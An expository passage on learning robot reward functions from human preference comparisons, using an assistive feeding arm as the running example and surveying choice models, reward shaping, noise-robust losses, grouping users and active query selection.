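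The task suited the Gaussian process because some targets needed a medium speed or angle. When the researchers simulated users whose true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted sum learned faster, though the Gaussian process caught up. The Gaussian process also depended on good questions, since it predicted only 62% of people's answers in the mini-golf study when it was trained on random ones. The calculations become slow with many features, and somebody has to choose the features.

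A neural network can take joint angles or camera images as input. Christiano and colleagues used networks that gave a reward to each observation and action, and collected 5,500 human answers for each Atari game. Torne and colleagues' network takes in everything the cameras have recorded up to each moment. Such a network can reward a feeding arm for waiting until the user has swallowed, even when the current image alone doesn't show whether they have.

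This flexibility requires a lot of data, and even many pairs don't guarantee success. Muslimani and colleagues fitted networks to an average of 5,700 pairs per person for a simulated hopping robot. Policies trained on the learned rewards earned about 990 points of true reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward itself. The researchers derived the pairs from ratings, and one rating contributes to many pairs, so the data held less information than 5,700 separate answers would. Christiano and colleagues came much closer to the true reward with 700 answers, probably in part because they kept asking about the robot's latest behaviour.

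A single user of a feeding arm is unlikely to answer hundreds of questions, so a weighted sum or Gaussian process with carefully chosen features is probably more realistic than a neural network trained from scratch.

### Training the reward, then the policy

Before fitting a reward function, researchers should set aside some trajectories for testing, along with every clip cut from them. Setting aside pairs is not enough. Twenty recorded bites make 190 pairs, and if a random fifth of the pairs go into the test set, nearly every bite in it will also appear in training. A network can then score well on the test by memorising which bites tend to be preferred.

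Setting aside five bites for testing avoids this. They make 10 test pairs, the other fifteen bites make 105 training pairs, and the 75 pairs that mix the two groups go unused. It is best to divide the bites before asking any questions, so that the user doesn't spend time comparing the mixed pairs. Ten test pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points if accuracy is 80%.

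Deciding when to stop training requires another group of trajectories, the validation set. The loss on the training answers usually keeps falling, but the validation loss eventually rises as the network memorises individual answers. Early stopping keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. Christiano and colleagues instead tuned a penalty on large weights so that the validation loss stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss.

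They also trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their outputs. They normalised each network's output before averaging because its scale and zero point are arbitrary. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but not errors that come from questions nobody asked, since all three networks lack those answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging the fitted reward by its held-out accuracy, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. When a well-calibrated model assigns answers an 80% chance, those answers occur about 80% of the time.

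To train the policy, the program replaces the simulator's reward with the learned one and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Trial and error is too slow for most real robots, so Torne and colleagues work from recorded runs. They score each run with the learned reward, train a policy to reproduce the actions that go with each score, and then run the policy with a high score as its input.

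One successful run is weak evidence that a reward is good. Muslimani and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of eight features to 148 comparisons of simulated moon landings. They repeated this with ten random seeds, training a policy each time. On average, the policies landed on the pad in 50% of runs, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. That is about as high as the standard error can be with ten seeds, so roughly half of the fitted rewards must have worked almost every time and the rest almost never. Policies trained on the game's own reward always landed on the pad, which suggests that the failures came from the fitted rewards.

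### Strength of preference and consistency

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of choice identifiable if unlimited answers would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the user's own. The recovered function can assign different rewards, so some of the ambiguity comparisons leave is harmless.

They can't separate how strongly a user feels from how consistently they answer. Suppose every pair differs by 1 unit of a single feature. If the user picks the higher value 95% of the time, the best-fitting weight is $\ln 19=2.9$. If they pick it 75% of the time, it is $\ln 3=1.1$. The lower weight could mean that they care less about the feature or that they were tired. Adding a consistency parameter $\beta$ to the model makes this explicit:

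$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))\big)$$

Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Multiplying an entire reward function by a positive number does not change which policy is best, but the scale of a learned reward matters if an engineer adds it to other reward terms. Muslimani and colleagues did this in a racing simulator, where they learned the weight for progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. They labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, but the model could not fit all of them. Cross-entropy gives such misfits a lot of influence because the update for each answer is multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer. This factor is 0.95 for an answer given a 5% chance and 0.05 for one given a 95% chance, so one bad misfit can cancel nineteen good fits.

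The progress weight stalled at 0.5. With a loss that levels off for large errors, it reached 7.0, and the average lap time fell from 278 to 271 seconds. A feeding arm could have the same problem if an engineer adds a fixed penalty for contact force. If a user answers erratically, the weights learned from their answers will shrink and the force penalty will outweigh them.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that inattention only rescales the reward if the user pays the same attention to every pair. If attention varies between pairs, generally no reward function matches the answers exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting then finds the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs the program asks about more often therefore count for more. In their simulation of answers that no reward function could match,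 the average error in the predicted probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 answers, compared with 2.8 when a match was possible.

A user who always picks the better bite can reveal less than one who sometimes picks the worse one, because the consistent user's answers are the same whether the better bite is better by 1 point or by 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a user picks the worse bite shows how large the gap is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but warn that the result relies heavily on people's errors following the model exactly.

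The size of the gaps between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a spill is worth 0, a quick bite is worth 10, and moving quickly causes a spill half the time. Moving quickly is then worth 5 on average. The robot should hurry if a slow bite is worth 4 and take its time if a slow bite is worth 8, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

### A constant added to every step

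If both clips in a comparison last 20 steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $20c$ to both returns, so the difference between them stays the same. The answers therefore provide no evidence about $c$. But a policy can often control how long a bite lasts, and then $c$ can change its behaviour.

Suppose the intended reward is −0.1 per step, plus 5 for delivering the food, which ends the bite. Delivering it in 10 steps earns 4 points, and hovering for 100 steps earns −10. Adding 0.2 to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but hovering now earns more than delivery, 10 points to 6. Normalising the rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this because it is another way of picking a constant.

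If a simulation stops whenever the robot falls over, the robot can also learn something about the task from when episodes end, even without a useful reward. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes for this reason, and the documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning, also warns against them. For feeding, a simple solution is to give every simulated bite the same number of steps, with the arm resting after delivery. Comparing whole bites of different lengths also helps, because the constant added to the reward at each step no longer cancels out.

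Groups of trajectories that are never compared with each other can have different constants. *ResponseRank* explains that answers only support comparisons between items that the training comparisons connect. If the user only ever compares fork bites with fork bites and spoon bites with spoon bites, the answers don't show which utensil they prefer. This is only a problem if the robot chooses the utensil instead of the user.

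### Potential-based shaping

Reward can also move between the steps of a trajectory without changing which policy is best. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full, and the potential must be 0 in any state that ends the episode.

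For the feeding arm, let the potential be minus the distance from the spoon to the mouth in centimetres, with no discounting. Moving from 30 to 20 centimetres earns $-20-(-30)=10$ points, and moving back loses them. Over a whole bite, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

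The final potential is 0, so a bite that starts 30 centimetres away gains 30 points, whatever route the spoon takes. The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy gains the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The same cancellation works with discounting. A bonus of 1 point for every step near the mouth is not potential-based, because the arm keeps the points it collects by hovering there.

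Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward doesn't change the best policy. They also proved that any other change except rescaling may alter the best policy, unless the engineer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of hand-written bonuses to bonuses that were not potential-based.

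Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of any two complete runs that start in the same state, so comparing the runs can't detect it. This makes a plot of learned reward over time hard to interpret. Torne and colleagues found that a reward learned from overall preferences spiked near the end of a table-setting run, although the robot had not just completed anything major. They considered the spike an error in assigning credit, but it could also be harmless shaping. The plot can't distinguish the two, because comparisons of whole runs constrain only the totals. Distances that ignore shaping, such as EPIC, are a better way to compare two reward functions.

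Shaping can still affect how quickly a policy learns. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic answers, and these policies did slightly better than ones trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

Short segments can reveal shaping because they start and end in different states, so the potentials at the two ends don't cancel. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is known, unlimited noisy comparisons of segments of every length would determine the reward for every physically possible step. But their result assumes that people judge a segment only by the reward within it. Someone who sees a spoon stop just short of the mouth may also be judging what will happen next.

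## Allowing for how people choose

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher return and make more mistakes when the two returns are close. Real users may instead make mistakes unrelated to how close the returns are, or judge a clip by something other than the reward earned within it. The program will still find a reward function that fits their answers as well as possible, but more answers won't necessarily bring that function closer to what they want.

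*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model of choice can't explain what people do when their reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from their behaviour. Researchers can test a model by teaching people a reward function and watching how they choose.

### The rationality constant

Researchers also call the consistency parameter $\beta$ the rationality constant. When it is 0, a person chooses at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. The standard model sets it to 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by supposing we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average. The formula describes the most random pattern of choices that fits this average, so it adds no other assumptions. This makes the formula a sensible default, but doesn't show that people choose this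 way.

A program can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward using one user's answers alone, but $\beta$ matters once something else fixes the scale. Suppose a program starts with two equally likely candidate rewards. The left bite is worth 1 point more under the first, and the right bite is worth 1 point more under the second. A user with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks the worse bite 38% of the time. If the program assumes a $\beta$ of 3, it assigns 95% probability to the wrong reward after one such mistake. With the correct $\beta$, it would assign 62%.

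*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from data helped even when people's errors were systematic. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating it requires a calibration reward, meaning questions for which the researchers already know the reward. With a feeding arm, they could ask the user to pick the bite that spills less and count the errors, although people may be more careful about spills than about speed.

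The constant can also vary between questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it for individual comparisons of language model outputs, so that answers distorted by a cognitive bias have less influence.

### Imitating imperfect users

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, gives synthetic users several human weaknesses. *RIME* (2024) tests a method designed for noisy answers on similar synthetic users.

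| Weakness | What the synthetic user does |
|---|---|
| Random choice near a tie | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs produce more errors |
| No visible difference | Answers "equal" if the returns differ by less than a threshold |
| Short-sightedness | Multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$, so the end counts most |
| Skipped pair | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
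| Outright mistake | Reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$, however clear the choice is |

Short-sightedness can hide a fault. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the first step of a 20-step clip counts only 14% as much as the last, so a violent jerk as the arm starts moving barely affects the answer. Skipping removes the pairs in which both bites are bad, so the program learns little about which bad bites are worst.

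Outright mistakes are easy to build into the model:

$$P(A\succ B)=(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)+\epsilon\,\sigma\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 5%, every answer has at least a 5% chance, so no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. Without this term, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair can add far more.

These weaknesses matter in practice. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two methods tested on the benchmark did well only when the synthetic user made no errors, and did significantly worse as its answers became more random.

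### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

All of these synthetic users still judge a clip by the reward earned within it, called its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which this seems wrong. A vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one two-step clip it drives towards the goal, and in another it drives away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Most people would probably prefer the clip in which the vehicle gets closer.

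The paper proposes that people choose by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that the robot can still earn from state $s$. If nothing random happens, the regret of a segment $A$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(s_0)-\big[R(A)+V^*(s_T)\big]$$

and the chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))$. This is different from policy regret, which measures the return lost by following a learned policy.

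If the vehicle starts five steps from the goal, $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. Driving towards the goal leaves it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Driving away leaves it seven steps from the goal, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

The same thing can happen with a feeding arm. Suppose a clip ends with the spoon moving quickly towards the user's eye. The spoon hasn't touched anything yet, so a reward that penalises only contact gives the clip a perfect score. A person watching would object because they can see what is about to happen.

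When outcomes are partly random, regret removes the effect of luck by comparing each action's expected result with that of the best action. If the arm rushes and happens not to spill, regret still counts the unnecessary risk, while partial return counts the clean bite. A third model, change in expected return, includes the values of the first and last states but keeps the effect of luck.

### What people did when they knew the reward

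To compare the models, the researchers taught people a reward function for driving a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Participants learned these amounts as dollars, practised driving, and then compared pairs of three-step segments. After the researchers removed people who seemed inattentive or confused, 50 people and 1,812 preferences remained.

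Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that a typical answer was given a 57%, 54% and 50% chance, so regret was a modest improvement and left much unexplained. But people clearly considered more than partial return, since even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the segment that left the van better placed.

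The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, which is closer to what one user of a feeding arm might give, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. The researchers had also added comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

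However, participants had just learned how the van moved and what everything cost. A new user of a feeding arm may not know whether a smoother approach was possible. *SP3O* (2026) criticises the regret model for assuming that people know how actions change the situation, and proposes a model between the regret and partial return models that requires less of this knowledge.

The paper also proves that regret is identifiable. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so with unlimited answers about every possible pair, the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in each state. This works even if people never make mistakes. Partial return can fail in that case and when episodes vary in length, and it can't recover the discount factor if each segment is only one step long. But the proof assumes that people choose by regret, so it shows only how useful their answers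 would be if they did.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by regret but the program assumes partial return, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is how much return an action loses compared with the best action in the same state. For the vehicle above, driving towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and driving away has an advantage of −2, although both have a reward of −1.

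An exact advantage function used as the reward would lead to the same best policies as the true reward, because it equals that reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. It would also make training easier, because the reward for each step already shows which action is best.

Errors in the approximation are dangerous because comparisons between segments of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every step. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, driving towards the goal earns 1.5 points and driving away loses only 0.5. The vehicle can then earn 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it earns the most by never arriving. If the values are too low, every step loses points and the robot tries to finish as soon as possible. A feeding arm that should hold the spoon still until the user is ready might end the bite early.

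Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic answers based on regret. They compared training a policy on the learned function as if it were a reward with taking the action that had the highest learned value. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the better method depended on whether the vehicle could gain points by going in a loop, as they had predicted. Mistaking the learned function for a reward is usually harmless, but they could not explain what makes a loop gain points, so designers can't easily tell when the mistake will cause problems.

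One partial solution is to let some clips continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. This gives the learned values a fixed point of reference. In the experiments, this change moved the value of the best action in each state closer to zero, the correct value, but not all the way.

Choosing the action with the highest learned value avoids the problem, but this is difficult when a robot arm can move its joints in countless ways. An advantage function also depends on how the robot moves, so it may not carry over to a different arm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses Contrastive Preference Learning, which assumes people choose by regret and fits a policy directly to their answers, so there is no separate reward function to inspect or correct.

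### The case for partial return

Partial return is much simpler to fit because it only requires adding up the rewards in each clip. Regret also requires $V^*$, the best return still available from each state. Because $V^*$ changes with the learned reward, calculating it exactly would mean solving the whole task again after every update. The van study approximated $V^*$ using a set of policies prepared in advance, with a method for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

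Researchers can also choose clips for which the two models agree. If both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing random happens, the starting values cancel and the final values are zero, so regret and partial return predict the same choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories to avoid the problems of partial return on short segments. The drawback is that the program has to work out which parts of a trajectory made it better.

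For a feeding arm, comparing whole bites from the same starting position and fitting partial return is probably the best place to start. Luck still makes some difference, since food can slip or the user can cough.

### Teaching people to answer like the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a similar delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

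They first showed participants the partial return or regret of each segment, without telling them to use it. Each group, including a control group that saw neither number, had about 40 people. Seeing either number moved people's answers significantly towards the matching model and improved the learned rewards. This isn't practical with real users, because calculating either number requires the reward that the researchers want to learn.

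They then taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely. Training in regret led to better reward functions, but training in partial return led to worse ones, which the researchers attribute to partial return's problems with identifiability. When people trained on the van and then answered questions about a spaceship, only the partial-return training still changed their answers significantly. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

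Changing the question had a smaller effect. Groups of nine people saw one of three wordings:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The second wording moved answers significantly towards partial return. The third moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the task with random tunnels, a question intended to favour change in expected return moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

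The researchers say that they changed how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't really test this, because they told participants what to value. A user of a feeding arm has their own preferences, and the wording of the question could change which of these the robot learns. Someone who dislikes seeing a spoon come straight at them might ignore that dislike if asked only about "immediate outcomes", since the food arrives safely either way.

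Clarifying a question is reasonable if the user would accept the clarification, and it can add information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judging outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judging decisions shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea. Training someone to apply a formula is riskier because they may stop consulting their own taste. With a real user, it is safer to ask which bite they prefer and then check whether they like the resulting behaviour.

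### Limiting the pull of answers that don't fit

Another option is to accept that some answers won't fit and limit their influence. Muslimani and colleagues do this with Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores how well a reward function's ordering of trajectories agrees with a person's. For $N$ comparisons, the loss is

$$L=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\tanh\big(\alpha\,(R(A_i)-R(B_i))\big)$$

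Here $y_i$ is 1 if the person preferred $A_i$ and −1 if they preferred $B_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference in return. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, each answer adds between 0 and 2 to the loss before averaging, however badly the model fits it.

Suppose the model scores the bite the person rejected 3 points above the one they chose. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude of 0.95. Soft-TAC with $\alpha$ set to 1 reduces this to 0.01, so the person's answer has almost no effect on training. Soft-TAC also produced the faster laps in the racing simulator.

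The researchers illustrate the effect with five items with feature values from 0 to 4. Four comparisons correctly favour the item with the higher value, and one wrongly favours the item with the lower value. Training with Soft-TAC raises the feature's weight to about 2.3, while with cross-entropy the weight levels off at about 0.5. But both weights are positive, so they rank the five items in the same order and differ only in scale. The Soft-TAC loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the value of 2.3 depends on when training stopped.

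Muslimani and colleagues prove that noisy answers lead to the same best reward function as clean ones if the chance of a reversed answer is below one half for every pair, some available reward function fits all the clean answers, and $\alpha$ approaches infinity. The chance of a reversed answer can vary between pairs.

The proof relies on the fact that the losses for the two possible answers always add up to 2. If an answer has a clean loss of $\ell$ and the person reverses it with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

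$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,(2-\ell)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell+2\eta$$

If $\eta$ is below one half, this is lowest when $\ell$ is 0. A reward function that fits every clean answer is therefore still the best choice, even if some pairs are noisier than others.

These conditions are demanding. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, the loss just counts wrongly ordered pairs, so a program trying to minimize it has almost no slope to follow. The experiments used an $\alpha$ of 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. Counting wrong pairs also ignores how often a user makes mistakes, which can indicate how far apart the rewards are.

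Soft-TAC had higher average scores than cross-entropy on three tasks with human labels, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Reaching arm, true return | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 |
| Hopping robot, true return | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 |

The reaching arm came closest to a clear improvement, but both methods scored far from the −3.5 that policies trained on its true reward achieved. In the racing simulator, the researchers also used 118 human preferences to teach aggressive and timid driving. As intended, Soft-TAC's aggressive drivers left the track significantly more often than those trained with cross-entropy. Its timid drivers did not differ significantly from cross-entropy's. Soft-TAC is worth trying when some answers seem wrong, but the evidence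 that it learns better from people is still weak.

Ignoring answers that don't fit is also risky, because they may be correct. A user might want a level spoon for most foods and a tilted one for yoghurt. If the reward function has no feature for the type of food, the yoghurt answers look like mistakes.

### Users who want different things

Answers can also conflict because they come from different people. A single reward function fitted to all their answers may suit none of them, or may suit the majority but serve everyone else poorly.

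Myers and colleagues fit several reward functions at once to rankings, without knowing which person gave each one. If there are $M$ reward functions and a share $\alpha_m$ of the rankings follows reward function $R_m$, the probability of a ranking $x$ is

$$P(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,P_{\text{PL}}(x\mid R_m)$$

where $P_{\text{PL}}$ is the Plackett-Luce probability. The program learns both the reward functions and their shares. With rankings of $K$ trajectories, the theory guarantees that it can separate up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2\rfloor!$ reward functions, so separating more than two takes rankings of at least eight.

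If one person has different reward functions in different situations, the robot still has to find out which one applies now. For a feeding arm, a "slower today" button may be enough.

If the program knows who gave each answer, it can group similar users instead. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREC, a method for cases where each person gives few answers and testing a separate policy for everyone would be too expensive. PREC learns one reward function and one policy per group, and the developer chooses the number of groups.

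PREC uses "good" or "bad" labels for single segments instead of comparisons. It first learns to represent the robot's movements by predicting how each action changes the state. This uses everyone's recordings but none of their labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it. It then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each user to the reward function that best explains their labels.
2. Refit each reward function to the labels of its own group, with a small weight on everyone else's.

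The small weight stops a reward function from fitting too closely to a group with only a few members.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 synthetic users who gave 50 or 100 labels each. The users put different weights on three qualities, such as posture and energy efficiency. A score from −1 to 1 measured how well the groups matched these weights. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the next-best method scored 0.27. With two groups, the scores were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62.

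With three or five groups and no noise, PREC's policies satisfied users better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Separate policies did worse because each user had given too few labels, so their disadvantage might shrink or disappear with more labels per user.

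Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots. Their synthetic users differed in only three qualities, and all used the same threshold for calling a segment good. People who need a feeding arm may differ in ways that no group captures, such as which side they can turn their head towards. A group's reward could still be a useful starting point for a new user, as long as that user's own answers can override it.

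## Choosing the next comparison

A user will soon tire of comparing every pair of recorded bites, and the program would learn almost nothing from many of the pairs. If every reward function that fits the answers so far predicts that the user will pick the left-hand bite, there is little point in asking about that pair. Active learning means choosing each question by how much its answer is likely to narrow down the reward functions that still fit.

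To choose its next question, the program keeps a sample of candidate reward functions, often about 100. It calculates the chance of each answer to each possible question under each candidate, and uses these chances to score the questions. It asks the question with the best score, updates the sample with the user's answer and repeats. Planning the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so most programs plan only one question ahead.

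### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by volume removal. As *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes it, the aim is to remove as much as possible of the space of reward weights. After an answer, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 until the program rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the average chance of the answer "left" across the candidates is $\bar p$, the expected shortfall is

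$$2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

Expected information gain leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the user's own inconsistency. With $M$ equally likely candidates, where $p_m$ is the chance of "left" under candidate $m$ and $H$ is the number of bits in a two-way answer,

$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one for a user who likes slow bites and one for a user who likes fast ones. The table lists scores for four possible questions.

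| Question | Chance of "left" if the user likes slow bites | Chance of "left" if the user likes fast bites | Volume removal | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left is much slower | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The clips look the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only a slow-bite user would care | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Left is better either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the top row, the average chance of "left" is 0.5, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. The user's own inconsistency accounts for 0.47 bits of that, and the remaining 0.53 bits are the information gain. Volume removal depends only on the average, so it scores the second row just as highly, even though the user could only guess.

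Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical clips always gets the highest possible volume removal score. They argue that the criterion works in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on a more useful pair. Adding an "about equal" button stops identical clips from scoring highest.

They compared the two criteria with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in a random order. People found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour those questions led to. But the researchers had asked everyone to rank the features by importance beforehand, to keep their answers consistent. Answers from users who haven't done this might fit a weighted sum of the features less well.

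The 2019 paper gave a proof that choosing questions greedily by information gain, looking only one question ahead, comes close to the best possible sequence. In their longer paper a year later, Bıyık and colleagues say that there is no such guarantee, because it would require that a question never becomes more useful after other answers come in. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, which is a poor measure of how well the program learns.

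Choosing questions also takes time. In one of their studies, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. The researchers later sped this up by preparing 500,000 random pairs in advance and searching only among those.

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to have the program first learn what it can without them. In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for moon landing and 20 for a reaching arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, which is hard to control well. For a feeding arm, a short questionnaire about speed and stopping distance could provide the starting point instead.

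### Asking only about differences that matter

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward function equally, including uncertainty that will never affect the robot's behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the engineer choose a measure of alignment, $f$, which says how well two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The program then picks the question after which two randomly drawn candidates should agree most:

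$$\text{score}(Q)=\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid w)\,P(q\mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid w)\big]}$$

Here $q$ runs over the possible answers, and $w$ and $w'$ are two independent draws from the current sample of candidates.

Suppose we don't know whether a user likes fast or slow bites, or whether they mind the arm passing over a laptop. The four combinations are equally likely candidates for the user's reward function, and the user always answers correctly. Asking about either preference gives 1 bit, so both questions have the same information gain. Suppose also that the user never has a laptop at the table. The engineer sets $f$ to 1 if two candidates rank all the bites at this table in the same order, and to 0 otherwise. Two random candidates agree half the time. After the speed question they always agree, so that question scores 1, while the laptop question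 scores 0.5 because they still agree only half the time after it.

The researchers tried three measures: whether two reward functions predict the same answers, how they rank a set of trajectories, and the EPIC distance. They tested all three on the feeding task from *Assistive Gym*. A synthetic user compared the movements of one model of robot arm, and the learned reward had to work on another. Each measure led to better rewards for the new arm than information gain did, whichever measure the researchers used to score the result. But the task was simple, because the true reward depended only on how close the spoon was to one of 20 target positions.

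This method relies on the engineer to know which situations matter. If the engineer leaves laptops out of the test trajectories and the user later works through lunch, the program will have skipped the relevant question by design. The same approach could be used to ask questions about a fault that someone has already found.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for active preference learning, includes a related criterion based on regret. The criterion selects two plausible reward functions for which optimizing one would score poorly under the other, and the user is shown the best trajectory under each. Ellis and colleagues point out that this requires finding the best trajectory for any reward function, which can be impractical.

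### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural network

Sampling candidate reward functions is straightforward when they have only a few weights, but harder when they are neural networks, since even a small network has thousands. The usual substitute is to train an ensemble, like the three networks that Christiano and colleagues trained, and select pairs for comparison on which the networks' predictions differ. Training several networks is slow, and they are still a small sample of the possible reward functions.

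In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train one network and track its uncertainty in a limited number of directions.

1. Train the network on eight answers and save its weights repeatedly along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. Together these form the subspace.
3. Describe the network's position in the subspace with a normal distribution, which has a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty.
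4. After each new answer, update both with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements.
5. Draw 100 networks from the distribution and use them to calculate information gain.

The filter updates using only the latest answer, while the alternatives in the study retrained on every answer so far. With 60 questions from a synthetic user, the method took about 12 minutes, while the slowest alternative took 13 hours. Across 12 simulated tasks, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as the four other methods.

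But choosing the questions contributed little to this result. The researchers averaged each method's log-likelihood on the test answers over the whole session. Active selection raised this score by only 0.01 compared with random questions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). An ensemble of five networks gained 0.12 from active selection but still scored lower. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well, so better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour.

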